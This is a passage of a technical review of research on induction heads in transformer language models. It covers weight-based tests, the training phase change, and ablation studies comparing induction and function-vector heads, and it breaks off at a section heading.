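A matrix can have only positive eigenvalues, such as 1 and 2, and still make "oak" less likely when the head attends to "oak". Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such cases and treat the eigenvalue statistic as strong evidence of copying, but not proof. The statistic agreed with their manual inspection of the weights.

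The other problem, which they raise themselves, is circularity, because they picked the heads for their strong K-composition and then tested the K-composition term. They answer that strong composition gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues, since a head that avoided matches would compose just as strongly. They are right about the sign, but the faulty measurement responded to heads whose queries use the same information that the previous-token head had moved, which is already close to what a matching head needs. If they selected the heads from the faulty diagram, the eigenvalue test was less independent of the selection than they thought at the time. The test on random tokens doesn't have this problem.

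Olsson and colleagues checked this further in 2022. For each head, they computed the matrix W through every head in earlier layers, weighted each matrix by how consistently the earlier head attended to the previous token, summed the results and took the trace, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues. In their small models, this number correlated well with the prefix-matching score from repeated random tokens, and OV eigenvalues correlated well with the copying score. So in these models, the behavioural definition, which they had adopted for use in larger ones, picks out much the same heads as the weights do.

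### The same behaviour by a different route

Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They call it pointer arithmetic. GPT-2 adds information about each token's position to its vector at the start, and heads can copy this information like any other.

In the first text, "fox" appears at positions 1 and 5. An earlier-layer head at position 5 attends to the previous copy of the token, at position 1, and copies its *position* into the vector at position 5. The induction head uses this in its query, shifting the 1 to a 2, and so attends to position 2, which holds "ink". This is Q-composition, because the earlier head changes the induction head's query. In the circuit from the two-layer models, the earlier head instead changes the keys that the query is matched against.

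An attention head can easily add 1 to a position if the model represents positions with sine and cosine waves. If position p is the point (cos pθ, sin pθ) on a circle, then moving to position p + 1 rotates the point by the angle θ, and the same matrix does this for every p.

The small Anthropic models could not have learned pointer arithmetic, because they add position information only when a head computes its queries and keys, so it never enters the vectors from which heads copy. Rotary position encoding, a popular method, has the same property. Still, the GPT-2 case shows that behaviour on repeated random tokens doesn't determine the mechanism. A head using pointer arithmetic could get a perfect prefix-matching score, while the trace test, which detects only K-composition with a previous-token head, could miss it.

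### How much the simple account recovers

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, reported replicating the two-layer result in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Induction heads appeared reliably in Redwood's two-layer attention-only models, often with one previous-token head and one induction head. The researchers found that the previous-token head copies information into a new part of the vector and the induction head's QK circuit translates it back, much as the toy model uses separate slots.

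They then replaced each head's attention pattern with the pattern it should have if the simple account were right, and left the rest of the head alone. They compared the resulting loss with the loss after removing the head:

share recovered = (loss without the head − loss with the idealised pattern) / (loss without the head − original loss)

Replacing the previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss increase caused by removing the head. For the induction head, an idealised pattern that attended to the first token and to exact [A][B] ... [A] matches recovered about 65%. Including longer matches, [A][B][C] ... [A][B] → [C], recovered a further 10 percentage points. For example, if removing the induction head raised the loss from 3.00 to 3.20, the idealised pattern would bring it down to 3.07, or to 3.05 with longer matches.

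About a quarter of the induction head's contribution is therefore unexplained, and Scherlis doesn't say what it consists of. The real head may match similar tokens as well as identical ones, select better among several earlier matches, or use context to detect when a repeat is unlikely. It may also do things unrelated to repetition. Redwood found some fuzzy copying of related tokens in the OV circuit, but the experiment left that circuit unchanged, so fuzzy copying alone can't account for the gap.

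The experiment also tested only where the heads attend. An idealised pattern supplies the right attention weights but doesn't show that the real head computes them by the route described. In the later post *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a researcher who had spent six months on interpretability at Redwood reports that the heads use many more paths through the model than the minimal circuit, and that the function of the extra paths is unclear. The researcher still thinks the minimal circuit is probably the best short description, meaning that no other choice of one path each for keys, queries and values would recover more of the loss. The post leaves open whether the account is "mostly true but missing details" or "only a small part of what's going on".

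The recovered share doesn't measure how much of the algorithm anyone understands. Exact repeats are easy to predict and may account for most of the gain, while the remaining quarter might need a much longer description than the first three. From the small-model work, researchers can say what these heads mainly do and name one route by which they do it. That description predicts what happens on inputs unlike anything in training, but it isn't a complete account of induction heads, even in a two-layer model.

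### From the mechanism to in-context learning

In the fifth of the 2022 paper's six arguments, Olsson and colleagues reason from this mechanism to in-context learning. They point out that an induction head amounts to a nearest-neighbour method, which looks up the most similar earlier case and predicts the same outcome. Such methods improve with more data, and here the data are the text so far. There are more earlier cases at the 500th token than at the 50th, so the head should lower the loss more at the 500th, and the in-context learning score measures this difference.

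The argument can start from observed behaviour, such as copying on random tokens, or from the weights, which can be used to predict the head's contribution without observing its behaviour. Either way, it assumes that what followed a token earlier is a good guide to what will follow it now. When a text has "Mrs Dursley" twice and then "Mrs Potter", induction makes the prediction worse. Repetition in ordinary text presumably helps on average, since training produces these heads so reliably.

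Olsson and colleagues grade the argument as follows:

| Share of in-context learning due to induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some | Strong, mechanistic | Strong, mechanistic | Medium, mechanistic |
| Majority | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |

The gap between the rows is justified, because the weights determine what a head does when it finds a match, but not how often matches occur in text. Suppose a head lowers the loss by 2 nats at every correct match and has no effect elsewhere. If correct matches occur at 5% of positions near the 50th token and at 10% near the 500th, the head contributes 0.1 nats to the score, a quarter of the 0.4 nats that Olsson and colleagues typically found. If they occur at 5% and 25%, the same head, with the same weights, contributes all 0.4.

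The "weak" entry comes from a process of elimination. In a two-layer attention-only model, Olsson and colleagues see only one other candidate for the source of in-context learning, the ordinary copying heads, and one-layer models have those too without developing much in-context learning. The 2021 analysis had also found that chains of two heads linked by V-composition had little effect on the model's loss. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the list of candidates is complete and that copying heads contribute no more in a two-layer model than in a one-layer one. The second assumption can't be checked by inspecting the weights of induction heads.

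The grades for models with MLP layers are harder to justify on mechanistic grounds. Olsson and colleagues could not yet reverse-engineer induction heads in these models, so "Strong" in the middle column must rest largely on the argument from behaviour. For large models they rely on the fuzzy version of the rule. The circuit allows this, since the toy induction head would work just as well if its slots stood for meanings, but they had no method for checking it in those models' weights.

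## Comparing models of different sizes and watching them train

Olsson and colleagues could not identify induction heads from the weights of large models, so they looked for indirect evidence. They saved copies of 34 transformers at intervals during training and checked whether in-context learning appeared at the same time as induction heads. They compare this to a neuroscientist learning what a part of the brain does by watching it develop.

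### The 34 models

Thirty of the models fall into three series. The other four belong to the smeared-key experiment, in which the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could support induction.

| Series | Models | Size | Training text | Snapshots of each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, attention-only | 12 | 1 to 6 layers | six on a mixture of web pages, books and code, six on books alone | 200 |
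| Small, with MLP layers | 12 | 1 to 6 layers | the same split | 200 |
| Full-scale, with MLP layers | 6 | 4 to 40 layers, 13 million to 13 billion parameters | an improved version of the mixture | 14 or 15 |

The small models all have 12 heads per layer and a context window of 8,192 tokens. Each trained for 10,000 steps of about a million tokens, with a snapshot every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens. For the full-scale models, the researchers saved a snapshot each time the step count doubled. In the relevant part of training, those snapshots are at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens. They are even further apart in the two largest models, because the number of tokens per step increased after 2.1 billion tokens.

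Olsson and colleagues could compare models that differ in depth, overall size and training text, and models with and without MLP layers. They trained each model only once, so their data can't show how much the results depend on the random seed, which sets the starting weights. In the full-scale series, the width of the vectors is always 128 times the number of layers, so the effects of depth and width can't be separated in that series.

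All models on the same dataset were also trained on the same tokens in the same order. This is a real weakness in a study of timing, because if every model changes at the same point, the cause might be something in the text at that point. The books-only models went through the same change, which is evidence against this explanation, but they are all small.

### The phase change

In models with more than one layer, the in-context learning score is below 0.15 nats early in training, rises abruptly, and then stays at roughly 0.4 nats until training ends. More than 75% of the final score forms during the rise. Olsson and colleagues call this period the phase change, by analogy with melting ice.

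They set the boundaries of the window from the slope of the score, so the score's jump falls inside it by construction. Their finding is that other measurements, which had no part in setting the boundaries, change there too:

- The prefix-matching scores of some heads rise abruptly, so induction heads form in this window.
- The loss curve has a bump. Loss normally falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, but here it briefly speeds up again, the only time in training that it does so.
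- The path of the model's predictions, which the per-token method below traces, turns sharply.

One-layer models form no induction heads, their loss curve has no bump, and they never develop much in-context learning. In the small models, the loss of deeper models first diverges from that of a one-layer model at the phase change.

The jump doesn't seem to depend on comparing the 50th and 500th tokens in particular. Before the phase change, loss largely stops improving after about the 50th token of a text, whereas after the change it keeps improving past that point.

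The paper gives two ranges for when the phase change happens. The main argument puts it at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for a large model, while the description of the small models puts it at 1 to 3 billion. Olsson and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The choice of window affects one of their checks. They say that the phase change doesn't coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings. In the small models, the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) rises over the first 1.5 billion tokens, and weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero, drops at about 5 billion. The rise ends inside the 1-to-3-billion window, as they acknowledge in the technical notes, and the drop is at the edge of the other window. The one-layer models had the same schedule and no phase change, so the schedule can't be the whole cause,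 but it could still affect the timing.

Later work has found other settings that do. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models from scratch on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size B (how many sequences the model reads before each update) from 4 to 512 and the context length C from 4 to 2,048 tokens, and they measured prefix-matching scores at 30 points in training. They fitted this formula to the point at which the score starts to climb:

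tokens read when induction heads emerge = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

With a batch size of B = 16 and a context length of C = 1,024, the formula gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates, before induction heads form. With B = 512 it gives about 410 million tokens, or 780 updates. The heads therefore form after fewer updates when the batch is 32 times as large, but after about nine times as many tokens. Predicted and observed values correlate at 0.986, and model size made no significant difference in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

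So the figure of "a few billion tokens" doesn't hold for all transformers. Olsson and colleagues trained all their models with the same context length and, at least up to 2.1 billion tokens, the same number of tokens per step, so models of different sizes should change at about the same time. The formula doesn't fit their models exactly. A million tokens per step is about 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens, for which the formula gives roughly 0.4 billion tokens, earlier than either stated window. Some gap is expected, because the formula gives only the start of the rise and Aoyama and colleagues trained only with contexts shorter than 8,192 tokens.

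Aoyama and colleagues also supply the repeat runs that the 2022 survey lacks. They trained six of their settings with three random seeds each, and the emergence points agreed closely. They measured the heads and the model's ability to complete a repeated pair but not the in-context learning score, so their results confirm when the heads emerge but not whether the score changes at the same time.

### Which predictions change

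The discovery began with the bump in the loss curve. According to the 2022 paper's list of contributions, Chris Olah, one of its authors, noticed the bump in a two-layer model, had the idea of looking at which tokens' losses changed most during it, and from there made the connection to in-context learning.

Averaging the loss over tokens discards this information. A snapshot with losses of 1 and 3 nats on two tokens has the same average as one with losses of 3 and 1, though the two make very different predictions. Olsson and colleagues therefore picked one random token from each of 10,000 texts and recorded every snapshot's loss on each token separately. Each snapshot is then a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions, and training is a path through that space.

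To draw each model's path through training, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They plotted 2,400 points, one for each of 200 snapshots of 12 small models, along the first two directions. Every model with more than one layer starts along much the same path as the one-layer model and leaves it during the phase change.

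The turn shows that the model's predictions start changing in a new way, but not how they change. To find out, Olsson and colleagues compared snapshots from the start and end of the phase change on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. Most of the differences were in repeated text. For example, "The Dursleys" is four tokens long and appears several times in the paragraph, and the loss on its last token, "leys", drops sharply during the phase change.

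Other predictions get worse after the phase change. "Mrs Dursley" appears twice early in the paragraph, before "Mrs Potter" appears. The model now predicts "Dursley" after the third "Mrs", so its loss on "Potter" goes up.

The error is better evidence of copying than the improvement is. Almost any progress in modelling language could lower the loss on a familiar name, but it is hard to see why general progress would make "Mrs Potter" harder to predict. A head that copies whatever followed "Mrs" last time would produce this mistake. Olsson and colleagues describe the paragraph as a single anecdote, and it can't show how much of the 0.4 nats comes from copying. Their more systematic comparison uses ablation, which the next section covers.

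### Whether the heads cause the jump

Olsson and colleagues argue that two such sharp changes are unlikely to coincide by chance in so many models. They conclude that some causal connection is almost certain, and that the simplest is that induction heads produce the in-context learning. If so, one might naively credit the heads with the 75% of the score that forms in the window. Olsson and colleagues give several reasons for caution.

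The data on large models are sparse in time. In the small models, a window of two billion tokens contains about 40 snapshots, enough to show whether two changes happened at nearly the same time. In the full-scale models, at most one snapshot falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. If the heads formed at 2.3 billion tokens and the score jumped at 4 billion, both changes would appear between the same two snapshots and look simultaneous. Yet the paper rates the co-occurrence argument "medium" for both small and large models.

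The appearance of induction heads and the jump in the score might also share a cause. An induction head needs one layer to use the output of an earlier layer. Perhaps a model learns to combine layers in this way during the phase change, and induction heads are one of several mechanisms this makes possible. The others could then cause part of the jump.

One-layer models can't help decide between these explanations, because they lack both induction heads and every rival mechanism that depends on combining attention layers. The *Harry Potter* comparison is more useful because it shows that copying is among the abilities that appear, but it doesn't rule out others appearing at the same time. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the drop in loss in a toy task to the emergence of an induction head, but a network trained on a toy task has little else to learn.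 To decide between the explanations in real language models, researchers have to intervene, either by removing the heads or by making induction easier without making everything else easier.

Attention heads don't take on all their specialised roles at once, which counts a little against a very broad shared cause. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed three public models through training and compared induction heads with attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token whatever the text says. In OLMo 1B, three heads passed the test for induction by 23 billion tokens, while attention sinks grew from 7% to 70% of all heads between 117 and 264 billion tokens. But attention sinks don't obviously require layers to work together, so this is little evidence against the narrower hypothesis about combining layers.

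### A score that hardly depends on the model

The last reason for caution is one of the stranger results in the paper. After the phase change, the in-context learning score is about the same for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. It is also about the same just after the phase change as at the end of training. Measuring the loss at other positions makes little difference.

Large models predict better than small ones at every position in a text. They gain most of this advantage within the first ten tokens, possibly because they have learned more about the world and need less context to interpret the text. After the 50th token, large and small models improve by about the same amount.

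The same score of 0.4 can be a larger proportional reduction in loss for a strong model than for a weak one. In the earlier example, the weak model removes 13% of its remaining loss and the strong one 18%. Olsson and colleagues think that 0.4 is probably harder for a large model to reach, since the easy gains are already gone, and that other mechanisms may have to help as training goes on.

They can't say why growing ability and growing difficulty should balance so closely. In a footnote, they suggest that what a model can learn from its context may overlap little with what it can learn in other ways, so the gains from context would not get harder to make as the model improves elsewhere. They have not tested either explanation.

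The score barely differs between a tiny model and one with 13 billion parameters, so it might also stay the same if the mechanism inside a single model changed. This weakens what we can infer from the score staying flat after the phase change. Olsson and colleagues accept this point and say that their case is stronger for the phase change than for the end of training.

### Changes behind the flat line

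Later studies of public models suggest that a good deal does change. Xu screened every attention head at ten points in training in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Pythia and OLMo are families of models whose developers publish snapshots from training, and OLMoE is a variant that uses only part of its weights for each token. The test sequences contain a random pair AB within random filler and end with a second A. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it put at least 50 times as much attention on B as it would on an arbitrary position.

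The strongest induction head in the fully trained Pythia 1B had scored 3.9 on this measure after 1.1 billion training tokens and 172 after 6.3 billion, which fits both of the 2022 windows. The number of induction heads also stabilized early in training in all three models.

The group's membership kept changing. Xu found that, in every model, about a third of the heads that passed either early or at the end of training passed at both times. In OLMo this was because more heads joined later, but in the other two models strong early heads dropped out. The scores of the two best induction heads in early OLMoE fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1 by the end of training.

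These results come from a single-author preprint and involve only three or four final heads per model, so one head more or less shifts the overlap a lot. The dates are also rough. For OLMo, one table shows a final induction head passing the test at 2 billion tokens, while the text puts the appearance of induction at about 10 billion. These details don't affect the finding that OLMoE's two strongest heads disappear. Xu didn't track the in-context learning score, so it isn't known whether the score stays flat in these models while the heads change.

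Few-shot accuracy develops differently from the in-context learning score. In seven Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appear near step 1,000 of 143,000 (roughly 2 billion tokens) and function-vector heads near step 16,000 (roughly 34 billion). Few-shot accuracy starts to rise when the induction heads appear and keeps rising long afterwards, so by this measure only the beginning of in-context learning falls within the phase change. Some heads score highly on induction early in training and lose that score as they become function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse.

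*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) finds a similar order in two OLMo-2 models, of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Its prompts contain labeled examples, with labels that repeat in some prompts and occur only once each in others. Both models could copy a repeated label at the earliest snapshot tested, after 21 and 42 billion tokens. Between 315 and 839 billion tokens, the smaller model learned to hold back when no label repeats. Retrieving a label by the class it belongs to came last in both models. The percentages are imprecise because there were only thirty prompts of each kind, but the sequence covers a stretch of training in which the 2022 score would suggest little change.

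None of the OLMo snapshots in that study are early enough to show copying as it forms. Aoyama and colleagues concluded that Pythia was the only public model family with snapshots from early enough in training. Independent evidence on the phase change therefore comes mostly from Pythia and from models researchers trained to study it.

### From small models to large ones

The sixth of the 2022 arguments extrapolates from small models to large ones. Olsson and colleagues have fairly strong evidence that induction heads produce most of the in-context learning score in small models, especially attention-only ones. Their measurements look alike at every size. All the models with more than one layer go through a phase change, gain about the same amount of in-context learning score, take similar paths through the space of per-token losses, and form induction heads. Olsson and colleagues ask where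 the difference would begin if large models used another mechanism, and why none of their measurements show it.

Part of the answer is that the measurements aren't very sensitive. The score is the same for models that clearly differ in ability (the constant-score puzzle). An induction head is also defined as any head that copies repeated random tokens, so finding such heads in a 40-layer model shows that the model can copy, but not what else it does with its context. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, used the same test to find likely induction heads in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, so his result has the same limit.

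The paper's appendix reports some differences between sizes. In the small attention-only models, induction heads form in the last layer. In the 24- and 40-layer models, most of them form in the first half. Full-scale models with more than 16 layers have a few heads that attend to the right token but lower its probability, and the line between induction heads and other heads is less sharp than in the small models. These differences don't show that large models learn from context in another way, but they do mean that the continuity between small and large models is incomplete.

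The rival explanation that Olsson and colleagues find most compelling is a version of the shared-cause objection that gets stronger with size, because larger models have many more possible combinations of heads. A small two-layer model has 144 pairs of heads in different layers, while the 40-layer model, with 40 heads in each layer, has about 1.25 million. If many kinds of combination form together during the phase change, then above some size those unrelated to induction could account for more of the jump than induction heads do. Plots of such a model might look much like the ones in the paper, with induction heads and the score rising between the same two snapshots.

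## Removing heads from trained models

Olsson and colleagues could not tell from watching models train whether induction heads cause the jump in the in-context learning score or only appear alongside its cause. In the small models, they could remove attention heads one at a time and measure how the score changed. They call these ablations "by far our strongest evidence" for the models tested. Later researchers have removed heads from models with up to 20 billion parameters, and their results seem to conflict.

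### The 2022 procedure

For each head, Olsson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 excerpts of 512 tokens:

1. On the first run, they saved every head's attention pattern and discarded the predictions.
2. On the second run, they replaced the chosen head's output with zeros, made all the heads reuse their saved patterns, and recorded the loss on each token.

With the attention patterns frozen, later heads attend to the same positions as before, and only the information they read from those positions can change. This makes the result easy to interpret in an attention-only model, where removing a head subtracts from the logits every term that passes through it. The researchers also tried a "full" ablation, in which later heads can change where they attend, but they base their main results on frozen patterns.

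A previous-token head contributes to induction by changing where the induction head attends. If the attention patterns are frozen, the induction head still attends to the right token after the previous-token head is removed. The method therefore attributes the copying to the induction head and almost none of it to the previous-token head, though the circuit needs both.

Olsson and colleagues repeated the procedure at every training snapshot. A series of six models, with one to six layers and 12 heads per layer, has 252 heads, so ablating each head at 200 snapshots takes 50,400 ablations. They report a total of more than 50,000.

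Ablating every head one at a time would have taken too much computation in the full-scale models. Each ablation takes computation in proportion to the number of parameters N, and larger models also have more heads to ablate. Olsson and colleagues estimate that the total computation grows as N^1.33, but their table of model sizes implies faster growth. The smallest full-scale model has 13 million parameters and 32 heads, and the largest has 13 billion parameters and 1,600 heads. Ablating every head in one snapshot of the largest would therefore take about 50,000 times as much computation as in the smallest, compared with about 10,000 times under their estimate. Later researchers avoided this by removing heads in groups, with one run per group.

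### What the small models lost

Olsson and colleagues measured how much removing each head changed the in-context learning score and how far it undid the phase change. For the second measure, they took the difference between the model's losses on 10,000 tokens at the start and end of the phase change, which gives a direction in the space of losses. They then measured how far the ablation moved the model along that direction.

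Suppose there are only two tokens, and the phase change lowers the loss on "leys" by 4 nats and raises the loss on "Potter" by 3. The vector of changes, (−4, 3), has length 5, so its direction is (−0.8, 0.6). If removing a head raises the loss on "leys" by 2 and lowers the loss on "Potter" by 1.5, the measure is 2 × (−0.8) + (−1.5) × 0.6 = −2.5, and the ablation has undone half of the phase change. Removing a head that helps equally with both tokens might raise each loss by 1, and the measure would be only −0.2. The measure is negative for induction heads.

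In the small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning score appears to come from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing one of the other heads usually raises the score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the model can predict some tokens either in the ordinary way or by using the context, so when an ablation damages the ordinary way, using the context helps more. Suppose a model has losses of 2.2 nats at the 50th token and 1.8 at the 500th, and removing a head raises them to 2.6 and 2.0. The model is worse at both positions, but the gap has grown from 0.4 to 0.6 nats.

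The attention-only result is strong because only the heads can bring in information from earlier text, and their contributions nearly add up.

In models with MLP layers, Olsson and colleagues regard the ablations as only suggestive that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning. An MLP neuron responds to the sum of its inputs. Removing a head can shift that sum enough to disrupt the neuron even if the head carried nothing useful, which makes the head look more important than it is. An MLP layer might also use information from two heads but work reasonably well with either, so removing either one alone makes it look unimportant.

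The same masking can happen without MLP layers. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the logit of the correct token, in a vocabulary of four tokens that are otherwise equally likely:

| Heads present | Probability of the correct token | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.993 | 0.01 |
| One | 0.870 | 0.14 |
| Neither | 0.250 | 1.39 |

Removing either head alone raises the loss by 0.13 nats, but removing both raises it by 1.38. The two separate effects add up to only 0.26, so testing one head at a time would miss about four-fifths of the pair's effect. Layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before the model computes its logits, can hide more of the effect by amplifying what remains after one head is removed.

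Olsson and colleagues also list results they can't explain:

- In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that develops in the second half of training is not an induction head, yet removing it has an effect similar to reversing the phase change.
- In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head changes the in-context learning score in the opposite direction from the others.
- In the four-layer model with MLPs, the effects are much less concentrated in a few heads than in any other model.

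The first of these is the most awkward for their case because it comes from the class of models where the evidence is strongest. The head appears too late to have caused the jump in the score, but it shows that a head is not necessarily an induction head just because removing it seems to undo the phase change.

### Larger models and few-shot tasks

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed heads from two openly available models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and measured few-shot accuracy. They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score and removed the top 1% or 3%, which is about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B and about 23 or 69 of the 2,304 in InternLM2-20B. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over 500 samples of ordinary English text. As a control, they removed the same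 number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, because heads in some layers may matter more than heads in others, whatever their function.

Some of their tasks use made-up patterns, so the model can't rely on what it learned in training. In one, the prompt shows four-letter strings labeled "Foo" if two letters alternate, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if the letters are random. In another, the labels depend on the categories of two words, for example "Foo" for a fruit followed by an animal and "Bar" for a piece of furniture followed by a profession. With two labels, chance accuracy is 50%. The table gives accuracy in percent, with 10 examples in the prompt for the two-label tasks and 20 for the four-label task.

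| Task | Model | Intact | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating letters | Llama-3-8B | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Alternating letters | InternLM2-20B | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| Word pairs, two labels | Llama-3-8B | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, two labels | InternLM2-20B | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
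| Word pairs, four labels | Llama-3-8B | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| Word pairs, four labels | InternLM2-20B | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Removing ten induction heads from Llama-3-8B lowers its accuracy on the letter task most of the way to chance, while removing ten random heads lowers it by about five points. The effect is usually smaller in InternLM2-20B. In the two-label word task, no example shares a word with the question, so the model can't solve it by copying word pairs literally. A later section covers heads that match by category.

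Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary language tasks such as judging sentiment. For these they measured the benefit of examples as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. On a task that asks whether a sentence is subjective, removing 1% of the heads in Llama-3-8B cut this benefit by 63.8% if they were induction heads and by 11.8% if they were chosen at random. On the sentiment task SST-2, removing induction heads cut the benefit by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without them. Hate-speech detection was an exception, where removing induction heads from Llama-3-8B did no more harm than removing random ones.

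To check that the heads matter because of induction, the researchers also left them in place and blocked part of their attention. A token could no longer attend to the tokens that had directly followed earlier tokens of the same kind. In the letter tasks, this meant blocking only labels, line breaks and colons. If the heads mainly do induction, blocking should do about as much damage as removal. In Llama-3-8B it usually did. With 1% of heads affected, accuracy on alternating letters fell to 65.3%, compared with 59.7% after removal. In InternLM2-20B, blocking did more damage than removal, with accuracy of 61.2% against 72.5% when 3% of heads were affected. Crosbie and Shutova infer that these heads depend on the induction pattern. But blocking could also do damage because a head's attention weights have to sum to one, so a blocked head attends elsewhere and passes on the wrong information,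 whereas replacing its output with an average, as in removal, is fairly harmless.

### Function-vector heads

Another kind of head attends to the label tokens that Crosbie and Shutova blocked. Todd and colleagues found in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) that the outputs of certain heads carry a compact summary of the task shown in the examples. Adding this summary, called a function vector, to the model's computation can make the model do the task without any useful examples.

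To find these heads, a researcher measures how much each one helps when the examples are useless. Yin and Steinhardt use the following procedure:

1. Run the model on prompts for a task, such as naming capitals, and average the head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that France might go with Tokyo and Japan with Cairo.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, with and without replacing the head's output by the average from step 1.

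function-vector score = probability of the right answer with the replacement − probability without it

If a prompt with shuffled answers ends in "Italy:" and replacing the head's output makes "Rome" more likely, the new output must carry information about the task, because the shuffled prompt does not.

In GPT-J, an open language model, Todd and colleagues found that the heads with the largest effects attend most strongly to the answers in few-shot examples. Induction heads might do the same, so the researchers also computed prefix-matching scores. Some of the heads are induction heads, but several others don't show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

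Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads on each score had no head in common in seven models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. Zero overlap means little in the smaller models, because 2% of the 48 heads in the smallest one is a single head. The two scores are still related. In most models, function-vector heads are at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads are in about the same range for function-vector score.

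They then removed between 1% and 20% of the heads, ranked by either induction score or function-vector score, and measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks that were not among the 26 used to compute function-vector scores. Removing function-vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. But removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads, and the two curves converged as they removed more heads.

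The lists of induction heads and function-vector heads increasingly overlapped, which could have explained this result, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test with some heads protected. When they removed induction heads, they kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, and when they removed function-vector heads, they kept the top 2% of induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the unprotected induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing the unprotected function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two had similar effects. They got similar results when they replaced the heads' outputs with zeros or with the outputs of other heads instead of averages. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function-vector heads, and that earlier researchers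 had credited induction heads with the effects of heads that act as both types.

### Later tests of induction heads

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, tested whether induction heads help when a token has been followed by several different tokens earlier in the sequence. They built sequences by repeating chunks of random tokens, such as "b c a" and "c b a", in random order. After "c", the next token is "a" in the first chunk and "b" in the second, so a model has to work out which chunk it is in. In a harder version, the chunks themselves form larger repeating groups.

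The researchers zeroed every induction head in three Qwen2.5 models. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little or no effect. The choice of task probably helps explain why the result is so clear, because the researchers had picked the induction heads for their behaviour on repeated random tokens, and the test sequences also consist of repeated random tokens. The test shows that models use these heads for a harder kind of repetition, but it is much closer to the definition of an induction head than a language task is.

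Saanum and colleagues also removed a single head that attends to the previous token and examined the effect on an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one, but it almost completely lost the ability to select the ones from the right kind of chunk. An ablation with frozen attention patterns couldn't have shown this change in attention.

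*Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, July 2026) reported the effect of removing only the strongest induction head from each of eight small open models. The test measured how well each model completed a repeated sequence, with 24 random heads from the same model as controls. The drop was 9.6 standard deviations larger than the average for random heads in OPT-125M, 4.3 in Pythia-160M and 2.1 in Pythia-410M. The effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 models. The p-value of 0.04 for the three clear cases is the lowest possible with 24 random heads (1/25).

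Saldaña Ulloa also removed the whole MLP layer at the same depth, which did at least as much damage as removing the head. In Pythia-70M, removing the MLP layer lowered the copying score by 2.16 points, and removing the head lowered it by 1.41. This is a reason not to credit attention alone, and Saldaña Ulloa limits the claim accordingly, but it doesn't show that the MLP layer carries out induction. An MLP layer processes every position and supplies information to every later layer, so removing one damages much besides copying. A fair control would be to remove the MLP layers at other depths. The weak results for GPT-2 are also hard to interpret, because if a model has several strong induction heads, the others can compensate for the removed one, as in the two-head example above.

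*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, from October 2026, compares three ways of building models with up to 3 billion parameters. An ordinary model trains all its layers from the start. A grown model starts shallow, and its developers repeatedly duplicate a block of layers, which then train separately. A looped model applies one block of layers several times. In the main comparison, the three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores lowered few-shot performance and raised loss late in a text more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. Function-vector heads remained important too.

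Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter less for few-shot tasks as models get larger. The October 2026 comparison shows that the heads' importance also depends on how developers build a model of a given size, so a result for Pythia or GPT-2 may not carry over to models with a different training history.

### Why the results seem to clash

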